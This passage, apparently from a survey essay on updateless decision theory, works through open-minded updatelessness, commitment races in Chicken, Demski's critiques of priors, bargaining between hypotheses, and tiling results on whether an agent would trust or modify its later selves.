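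1. the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and
2. against this adversary, the policies that the agent then considers best are worth less than the ones it considered best before, with both valued from the new state of awareness.

Alice meets both conditions, because her best policy was worth 0 against a normal predictor before the idea and is worth −1 afterwards.

A newly found policy can lead to the same loss even without a new hypothesis. Suppose Alice knows about both types of predictor and sets p at 0.2, but has considered only the policy of always daring. If the predictor dares, she will think of swerving. A normal predictor foresees this and dares. She compares −1 for swerving with −2 for daring, switches to swerving, and gets −1 from a predictor that would otherwise have given her 0.

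Averaged over both types of predictor, the discovery still helps her. She loses 1 against a normal predictor, which she meets 80% of the time, and gains 9 against a crazy one, which she meets 20% of the time, so her expected utility rises from −2 to −1. If p were 0.05, she would think of swerving, see that its expected utility of −1 is worse than the −0.5 from daring, and go on daring, so a normal predictor would gain nothing by prompting the thought.

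It also matters which policy the dare brings to mind. If Alice thinks of reading the code as well as of swerving, a normal predictor has no reason to dare. Such a predictor does better if she thinks of swerving but never of reading the code. Its hint would be good advice by her own prior but would leave out the best policy.

Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable variant of open-mindedness. This agent revises its policy when its awareness grows, unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies it would have accepted before. In Chicken it always dares. With p at 1/2, this protects it from normal predictors, but it loses 5 on average, when it could have lost 1 by swerving. They point out that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer the optimal agent.

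Extended to newly found policies, the variant would forbid the Alice who had considered only the policy of always daring from switching to swerving. It would let her switch to the policy of daring unless the code always dares, because that policy gets 0 from a normal predictor, as always daring did.

### Does the race to commit start again?

In ordinary Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that such situations can produce commitment races. Each agent wants to commit before the other does, so it may commit before thinking carefully, while unaware of possibilities that would have changed its mind. Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness partly in response to this problem, since it lets an agent make up later for what it overlooked.

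In the discussion under their post, Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again. Suppose an agent commits to an outlandish strategy that the others had not thought of. The others then include the strategy in their priors, perhaps with a high probability, and conclude that they should have planned to give in to it. Any agent that foresees this has a reason to make such a commitment first. Kokotajlo granted that such a reconstructed prior is probably harder to change than someone's current beliefs, because behaviour that the prior already covers does not change it.

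The authors replied that the open-minded agent ends up doing what it would have done if it had been fully aware from the start. If Alice had always known about crazy predictors and thought them likely enough, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Others therefore have an incentive to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to consider. Kokotajlo asked why this is less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats might also have planned to give in if he had known from the start that they were coming.

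When a dare makes Alice think of a missing hypothesis, the reply depends on her being able to work out what p should have been without being influenced by the dare. If calm reflection would have led her to 0.05, and the shock of the dare leads her to 0.2, the opponent has got her to swerve by daring her. When the dare makes her think of a new policy instead, she has already settled on p, so the opponent can't make swerving score better by her prior. The reply is therefore stronger for overlooked policies than for missing hypotheses.

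By her own prior, Alice has nothing to gain from a race not to think of swerving. An Alice who could never think of it would get 0 from every normal predictor, but her average would be −10p. An Alice who might think of it gets the higher of −10p and −1. This holds in this game, where the predictor foresees her discovery exactly. A discovery at the wrong moment can do harm, as when the predictor misses her idea about the code and crashes into her.

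### When the prior itself is bad

So far, a newly found policy has counted as an improvement if the prior ranks it higher. Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that a prior doesn't always deserve this authority. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

In Demski's opening example, Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging every week, always using the result of the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so the agent pays $100 a week, whereas it would have received $10,000 a week if the coin had landed heads. The sums are in the same proportion every week, so an agent that was right to pay the first time is right to pay forever. After two years it has paid $10,400 for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by about the hundredth week, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

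His second example doesn't rely on this feeling. The agent's prior includes Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World probability q, the reward is R, and the agent will otherwise face one counterfactual mugging on Earth. Paying Omega is worth (1 − q) × $4,950, and refusing is worth q × R. If q is one half, the agent refuses when R exceeds $4,950. If q is one in a million, it refuses when R exceeds about $4.95 billion. It continues to refuse however long it lives on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it never stops giving weight to Lizard World.

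Broad priors contain many such worlds, and an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. Demski describes a possible requirement called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies the updateless rule using beliefs updated on everything it observed up to an earlier time f(t), which grows without limit. Such an agent is always somewhat updateless, but it eventually takes account of any given fact. It stops paying Omega for the old coin and stops trying to please the lizards. Without insisting on the requirement, Demski uses it to show what a plain updateless agent with a broad prior may fail to do, and asks whether a prior can be broad enough for learning and still avoid these traps.

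A better search can make a bad prior more harmful. Suppose the prior gives one chance in a million to a world that pays $10 billion to any agent that would recite a certain forty-digit number every morning on Earth. As long as reciting that number is not among the policies the agent considers, this world has no effect on what it does. If its search finds the policy, its expected value under the prior is $10,000 minus the small effort of reciting, so the agent starts reciting.

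One reader of Demski's post replied that worlds that reward a given behaviour might be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel. But even if these worlds cancel out for nearly all policies, an agent that searches through many policies for the one with the highest score is likely to end up with one for which they don't.

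Wei Dai questioned whether the problem had much to do with updatelessness. An agent that updates might also start out nearly certain that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would give such gods and lizards little weight, and Dai thinks philosophy has to work out what a reasonable prior is. He also saw nothing wrong with paying Omega every week. Demski answered that an updateless agent has Dai's problem and also a worse one, because it lets worlds that its observations rule out influence it forever, while an updating agent on Earth can at least dismiss them.

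Neither position gives an agent a reason to change its prior merely because it has thought of a new policy. If the prior is reasonable, as Dai supposes it could be, the agent should use it to value the policy. If the prior is bad, it was bad before the discovery, though the discovery may reveal the fault. For example, if a search through many policies ranks reciting a forty-digit number highest, that is a sign that something is wrong with the prior's weights. An agent that is unwilling to correct them has to recite the number.

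Demski imagines an opponent who argues that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski replies that an agent can think someone else's beliefs are more accurate than its own without knowing what they are, and it can think the same of its own future beliefs. The opponent answers that the agent can account for this using its present beliefs, by treating its future beliefs as an observation and planning a response to each set of beliefs it might come to hold.

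For this to work, her present beliefs have to represent every form the later ones might take. Later beliefs at least as complex as the present ones may not fit. A policy that the agent discovers late may also be too large. An early self with only a thousand bits of memory can't write out a million-bit program, so it has no estimate of the program's value. The early self's probabilities may still mathematically imply a value for the program, but only a later self can calculate it.

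The opponent could accept this and describe updating as a substitute for an ideal calculation that would take more computation. Demski wants to go further. He imagines people who build a powerful AI and can't tell which of two priors is really theirs. They would want the AI to find out and then use the right one, particularly if acting on a mixture of the two would lead to disaster. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still learning which prior we ought to use.

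### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's post also suggests that an agent could settle on its policy as if its hypotheses were bargaining with each other. In a small example, the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times, using the same toss each time. The heads branch and the tails branch bargain by choosing the number of payments, n, that makes the product of their final wealth as large as possible:

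(500 + 10,000n) × (500 − 100n).

The product is 250,000 if the agent never pays, 4.2 million if it pays once, 6.15 million if it pays twice and 6.1 million if it pays three times. It then falls to zero at five payments. So the agent should pay twice.

Suppose this agent has considered only "always pay" and "never pay". The product is 0 for always paying and 250,000 for never paying, so it never pays. If it had also thought of "pay twice", it would have done that instead. The ordinary updateless rule averages over the branches instead of multiplying them, so each extra payment changes the average by the same amount, and one of the two extremes is always best. An agent that follows the ordinary rule therefore loses nothing by overlooking the policies in between.

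Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the suggestion into a definite rule. The motivating case is an AI that gives even odds to two hypotheses about what people value. On one they value rainbows, and filling the world with rainbows is worth 100. On the other they value puppies, and filling the world with puppies is worth 90. The AI will soon be able to observe which is true. If each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where it is true, producing whatever people turn out to value is worth

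0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95,

and always making rainbows is worth only 50. The updateless AI learns what people want and acts on it, without any need to update.

But suppose that the value under each hypothesis also includes what the AI would have produced in the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while producing what people value is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

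Under the new rule, each hypothesis's fallback is the expected utility it would get from an updating agent's policy. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0, below its fallback of 90, so the agent can't choose that policy. Demski shows that the chosen policy is still the best one under some prior. He calls that prior the fair prior, to distinguish it from the honest prior, which contains the agent's actual probabilities.

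In this scheme, discovering a policy can have wider effects than it does under a fixed prior. Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, both have a fallback of 0. One policy gives them 4 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 3. The products of their gains over the fallback are 8 and 9, so the agent chooses the second policy. Now it thinks of a better way for an updating agent to act when A is true, which raises A's fallback to 2. Assume this idea improves neither of the original policies. The gains are now 2 and 2 under the first policy and 1 and 3 under the second. The products are 4 and 3, so the agent chooses the first. The discovery has reversed its choice between two policies it had already compared, although none of its honest probabilities has changed.

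Whether this is a fault depends on what the bargaining is for. If the fallbacks are meant to guarantee each hypothesis what a competent updating agent would have achieved for it, they should rise when the agent becomes more competent. The agent's choices will then remain provisional as long as it might think of better ways to update, even if the policies it has considered already include the best one.

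The rule also breaks down when two hypotheses rank outcomes in exactly opposite ways. No policy can then improve on the fallback under both, so the product of gains is never above zero and the rule doesn't favour any policy over the fallback. Demski acknowledges that a very broad set of hypotheses is likely to contain such pairs. One reader also disputed the verdict on rainbows, arguing that if both hypotheses really do give both worlds equal weight, the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski answered that people who don't know their true values can still see that the bargained policy is better by those values, whichever they are.

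### Learn the mathematics, keep the prior about the world

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, approaches the conflict between learning and updatelessness differently. She thinks an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. It would judge a new policy by its original probabilities for coins and predictors, together with all the mathematics it has done since.

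Learning from logic would help with a gap in Macé and colleagues' proposal. In their exchange with Kokotajlo, they considered an agent that faces a mugging over a mathematical statement and becomes aware of the statement only when it learns a proof of it. Open-minded updatelessness requires the agent to work out how probable it should have thought the statement at time 0. Macé and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how to set such probabilities, which an agent that learns from logic doesn't need.

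The same difficulty arises whenever an agent discovers a policy through a calculation that also reveals how well the policy will do. Suppose the agent at the safe ran F during its search and came up with "dial 481516". That policy is worth a tenth of a cent according to the agent's early beliefs, but $1,000 according to its present knowledge. An agent that learns from logic uses the $1,000 figure.

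In this case, an agent that kept its logical uncertainty could also open the safe, because it could have planned to run F and dial the output. Another reader of Demski's post described a similar choice between two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, where a long computation would reveal which is which. If it has time, an updateless agent does the computation and opens the envelope with $100, and otherwise it leaves both alone. Using the answer is already the best policy under the agent's prior, so the agent doesn't have to change its beliefs.

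The two approaches give different answers in a mugging over a digit of pi, where an agent that learned from every calculation would refuse to pay. Kosoy expects an agent following her own, less drastic theory to refuse eventually if Omega keeps using the same digit, and to pay if Omega uses a new one every time, for a suitable definition of "new". She believes her theory implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it. If Omega uses a single physical coin, an agent that sticks to its prior about physics keeps paying every week.

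Kosoy's agent has a separate phase for thinking. One part of the agent simulates possible plans, another learns from the results and writes a program, and a third uses that program to interact with the outside world. When assessing the agent's performance, Kosoy deliberately ignores any side effects of the simulations. She argues that this is fair because an agent should be judged by what it decides, not by the thoughts that led there. In such a theory, searching for policies can't hurt the agent by provoking someone who dislikes the search. The theory still allows a predictor that dares in order to make Alice think of swerving, because that predictor responds to what Alice will do.

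Alice's game also shows why an agent must be careful about which mathematical facts it acts on. Suppose she has the predictor's code from the start and can work out anything about it. If she works out only whether the code always dares, she can follow the best policy in the table and get an average of −0.2. If she runs the code to the end, she learns whether this predictor dares against her, which is also a mathematical fact. If she then takes the dare as given, she will swerve. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1 against both types.

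Kosoy suspects that her agent would avoid losses of this kind in problems that repeat many times, if the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's probabilities of taking each action and changes only gradually as they do. The normal predictor in Chicken doesn't meet this condition, because it switches from swerving to daring as soon as Alice becomes slightly too likely to swerve.

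## Would an updateless agent trust a later self that has searched further?

An agent needs rules for judging a late discovery only if it has left itself free to act on one. Beforehand, it can either commit to the best policy it has found so far and ignore any it thinks of later, or leave the decision to its later self, which will have considered more policies.

Suppose the best policy so far is worth 0.6, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it will find one worth 0.9 before it has to act. Fixing the policy now is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth

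0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69,

by the same kind of sum as in Hammond's growing trees. Waiting looks like the obvious choice, but it rests on assumptions that can fail.

### The argument for waiting

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor gives a general argument for waiting. N(a) is the agent's present estimate of action a, and L(a) is the estimate its later self will make. The agent doesn't know L(a) yet, but it has an expectation, E[L(a)].

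1. The later self takes the action it rates highest. That rating is at least as high as its rating of any particular action, so max over b of L(b) ≥ L(a) for every a.
2. The agent already knows this, so the same holds for its present expectations: E[max over b of L(b)] ≥ E[L(a)].
3. Since this is true for every a, it is true for the a with the highest expectation: E[max over b of L(b)] ≥ max over a of E[L(a)].
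4. If the agent expects its later estimates to equal its present ones on average, then E[L(a)] = N(a), and the right-hand side is what it would get by choosing now.

Diffractor thinks that logical inductors accept this reasoning in the limit if the set of actions is small enough, but warns that the interesting philosophy is hidden in the assumptions.

If the later self has a longer list of policies, the left-hand side can't go down, because adding items to a list never lowers its maximum. The agent therefore doesn't need an estimate for policies it can't name yet. But the fourth step compares the two selves' estimates for each action, which is impossible for an action that has no present estimate. The left-hand side is also only how good the later self will think its choice is. With many new policies on the list, the highest estimate may well be a mistake, as it was for the agent whose set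 of programs grew too quickly.

One premise is that deciding on an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to give that action if it waits. Diffractor calls this premise the most critical and dubious, and he describes two cases where it fails.

One involves an opponent that can see the agent's present commitments but can't predict what its later self will do. In Alice's game of Chicken, suppose the other driver swerves only if Alice has already thrown her steering wheel out of the window. If she throws it out, she gets 0. If she keeps it, the other driver dares, and her later self can choose between −10 for daring and −1 for swerving. So daring is worth 0 if she decides on it now and −10 if she decides on it later. Her later self may have thought of many more policies, but they can't change the other driver's choice, because he has already reacted to whether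 she kept the wheel.

The premise also fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the consequences of its actions, as Odysseus does when he has himself tied to the mast. An agent that keeps searching may adopt a policy that looks better than it is. Suppose the policies that the later self will rate at 0.9 are actually worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the agent should commit to its policy now.

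### Which earlier self to defer to

An agent that has waited may still have reason to decide as some earlier self would have wanted. Diffractor's rule for choosing that self depends on where the effects of the decision fall:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as what a predictor did after forecasting the decision, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that expected to be affected.
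- For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in.

UDT1.01 also corrects for misjudgments that an earlier self expected its successor to make, such as ignoring the special power of an early commitment.

In counterfactual mugging, the self to consult about the heads branch is the one just before the agent learned the result of the toss, because it is the most recent self that could still have made a commitment without knowing the outcome. A more recent self already knows that the coin came up tails and sees no point in paying. A self from a week earlier would say that the decision could wait until the agent was better informed. The agent can't consult its future selves, and its counterpart in the heads branch never had the power to bind it. If Omega used a digit of pi, there may not even be a fact about what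 that counterpart would believe.

If the agent doesn't think of paying until after the toss, its earlier self had no opinion about paying. The rule therefore works for late discoveries only if the agent can find out what its earlier self would have thought. Diffractor's queryable beliefs are meant to make this possible.

The agent can override its earlier self's wishes because it adds up all the effects. It may break a promise it made when one life was at stake if the whole world turns out to be at stake. If it finds a plan that saves the world and also keeps the promise, it will take that plan as long as the additional loss is less than one life. Whether it finds such a plan depends on its search. Diffractor admits to still being somewhat confused about when to defer to which self.

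He also discusses the update rule in Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, under which the earlier and later selves always agree. An agent in this theory considers a set of environments and judges each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. After an observation, it remembers two numbers for each environment: λ, the probability of getting that observation, and b, the expected utility contributed by cases where the observation doesn't occur. If a response is worth v after the observation in a given environment, the agent rates it at λv + b there.

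Suppose there are two environments, X and Y. In X, the observation has probability 0.2 and the agent expects 0.6 if it does not occur, so λ is 0.2 and b is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In Y, the observation has probability 0.5 and the agent expects 0.2 if it does not occur, so λ is 0.5 and b is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| Response | Value from here on in X | Value from here on in Y | Rating in X | Rating in Y | Worst rating |
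|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Found later | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent that considered only the value after the observation would prefer the first response, whose worst case is 0.3, to the second, whose worst case is 0. Before the observation it would have preferred the second, and an agent that remembers λ and b still does. When it thinks of the last response in the table, it can rate it the same way and adopt it, and its earlier self would have approved. To calculate λ and b, the agent needs to know what it does in cases where the observation doesn't occur, but not what it had planned to do after the observation. Discovering a response late therefore causes no conflict between the two selves, as long as the set of environments was right.

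### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

A way of deciding *tiles* if an agent that uses it doesn't want to change how its later selves decide. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first tiling results for updateless decision theory. The previous year, Demski had said he knew of none, so the claim that updateless decision theory tiles was only a conjecture.

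Their agent can take some actions that modify the agent itself. Each one forces particular responses to particular later observations, and each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent's observations include its memory.

The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, then for any policy that includes self-modification there is an equally good one without it, in which the agent pretends to modify itself and later does what the modification would have made it do. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already compared all its policies, so its later self has nothing left to decide. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent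 has to do new thinking in each situation. They want a result in which the earlier self can't predict what the later self will do but trusts it for more general reasons.

They therefore turn to Dai's original version of the theory, in which the agent picks one response at a time. This agent can get stuck with a worse policy, like the one that kept saying no after both lights and got $50, when saying yes after both would have paid $100. It would want to modify itself to escape. One of the results rules this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good as the agent's when judged separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

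Their most informative result allows only modifications that force a single later response and no further modification. Suppose the agent is considering one that would make it respond with c to some later observation. They argue as follows:

1. Modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to, if the later self would respond with c anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses, one now and one later, that involves no modification now.
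3. The best pair is worth no more than the agent can expect if its later self will supply the later half of that pair, whatever it turns out to be.
4. The agent is certain that its later self would arrive at the same response by looking for the best response to the later observation alone.
5. The agent is certain that its later self does choose in this way, so it can expect at least as much without the modification as with it.

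Step 3, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax, causes trouble for an agent that can't consider everything. Suppose the best pair is worth 0.8, but the agent has only found one worth 0.75. If it expects just 0.7 from whatever its later self comes up with, it would rather force the pair it has found. Step 3 rules this out by requiring the agent to value its later choice at 0.8 or more without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

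Step 5 also assumes a complete search, because it requires the agent to be certain that its later self will pick the best of all available responses. An agent with a limited considered set can at most be certain that its later self will pick the best of those it has thought of. If the later self remembers everything the earlier self found, the earlier self has less reason to interfere. If the later self might forget a good policy, the earlier self should write the policy down or force the later self to follow it.

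Demski and colleagues hope to extend their results to agents that are still computing. Such an agent's observations would be its complete states of belief, so its policy would have to assign an action to each of these states. A logical inductor has no prices for sentences long enough to describe them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that gives the inductor coherent beliefs about such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this and a few further coherence conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

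### Can an agent learn to trust itself?

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt to replace the assumption in step 3 with something an agent could learn. It is a draft on a notes site, with no named author, date or sign of peer review. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it can't be older than that.

The draft first supposes that step 3 fails by some amount ε, which would be 0.1 in the example above. It correctly concludes that the agent never prefers modifying itself to staying as it is by more than ε, because the argument uses step 3 only once and the other steps don't enlarge the error.

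The next claim is that the error shrinks, on average, as the agent learns. The agent faces the same problem every round, and a finite table gives each pair of responses a fixed value. It learns as Oesterheld and colleagues propose, by testing rules that recommend a pair and promise a reward. Its average reward approaches the value of the best pair, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

However, the draft treats this loss as the error in step 3. The loss measures how well the agent chooses, while step 3 concerns how well it *expects* to choose. An agent can choose well without trusting itself to do so. To connect the two, the draft relies on coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would suffice.

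The treatment of steps 4 and 5 has another gap. The proof needs accurate beliefs about what would follow from each response the agent might give. But the lemma it uses applies only to events that keep a positive probability in the limit. In the draft's account, the agent eventually gives one response with probability 1, so the lemma doesn't cover the others. A logical inductor can remain wrong about what would follow from those other responses, as with the agent that always took the $5 because it had never tried taking the $10.

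Even if these steps are granted, the main theorem assumes that the agent's actions in different situations are independent of each other. The draft gives two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can settle for the best policy among those that meet a condition it can check, which may exclude the best policy overall. Or it can commit to exploring, trying every pair of responses infinitely often but in an ever smaller share of rounds. If it experiments whenever the round number is a perfect square, it makes 1,000 experiments in the first million rounds, an average of one round in every thousand. It never has to modify itself to find out what a modification would be worth, because it can try the same pair of responses voluntarily.

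An earlier forum post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, warns that its argument fails if the agent takes exploration steps, since an exploring agent may not take its best action. An agent that already knew the best pair would gain by forcing its later self not to explore. The draft avoids this problem by considering only long-run averages, to which increasingly rare exploration steps contribute nothing.

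But an average can go to zero while the agent still occasionally wants to modify itself. The theorem would still hold if the agent strongly preferred to do so in every round whose number is a perfect square. If the modification is permanent, the agent needs only one such round to make it. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent modification is, because it never sees all the consequences.

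The duty to explore doesn't help the agent find policies it has overlooked, either. The table lists every response from the start, so the agent is testing known options, while Halpern and colleagues' agent explores to discover new ones. If an agent's later self might add a row to the table, the agent needs some reason to trust that self's estimate of a response neither has tried.

### When the two selves' choices are linked to different agents

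In all these proofs, the agent gets the same result from forcing a response as from leaving its later self to choose that response. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, gives an example where this isn't so. (EDT is evidential decision theory.)

Alice and Bob each choose an agent to act for them. Each agent then decides whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose an agent that never pays, or an updateless one that judges its options by her prior. If she and Bob both choose updateless agents, the agents will almost certainly make the same decision. But Alice believes her choice of agent is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his agent will do. She thinks he is equally likely to choose either kind.

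An updateless agent acting for Alice would pay. Its paying is strong evidence that Bob's agent, if updateless, pays too, so it expects

0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4,

compared with about nothing if it refuses. But Alice sees it differently. If Bob's updateless agent is going to pay, she expects $5 from it whichever agent she sends, so she can save $1 by sending the one that never pays. If Bob reasons the same way, neither side gets anything, whereas two updateless agents would have left each of them $9 better off.

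Finnveden suspects the point holds more generally. A parent that follows evidential decision theory wants its successor to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with the *parent's* choice, and doesn't care about the successor's own new correlations. The argument assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. If each side could see which agent the other had sent, choosing the updateless one would be much better.

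A reader of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gave a reason to doubt that even an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. The agent's current and later decisions are distinct, and according to its prior they may be correlated with different things. The earlier self has no reason to let the later one act on correlations that the earlier one doesn't share.

The objection affects step 1 of the tiling argument. Alice still expects $5 from Bob's agent if she forces her side to keep the dollar, but an updateless agent that decides on its own to keep the dollar expects about nothing, even though the action is the same.

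Extra searching can create a difference of this kind. In the same game, paying is worthwhile if it makes the other side more than 10 percentage points more likely to pay. Suppose an agent's present decision would raise that probability by 50 points, because the other side reasons much as it does. After the agent has considered many policies that the other side hasn't, its decision will raise the probability by only 5 points. The present self would pay, for an expected gain of $4, but the later self would refuse. The agent therefore has a reason to commit to paying before it searches further, if it can.

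Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent tiles. The counterexample would disappear if a later action were assumed to have the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He regards this as part of the usual assumption that the world responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it. The reader agreed that the assumption would probably be enough, but thought it was a big one. A human deciding how to program an AI probably makes much the same choice as other humans would. If the AI makes that decision a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice is more likely to match those of other superintelligences.

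Demski treats such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if an updateless agent tiles when the assumptions hold and chooses a reasonable successor when they don't. He thinks the theory may well need generalising, but he expects even the generalised version to need an assumption that excludes this counterexample.
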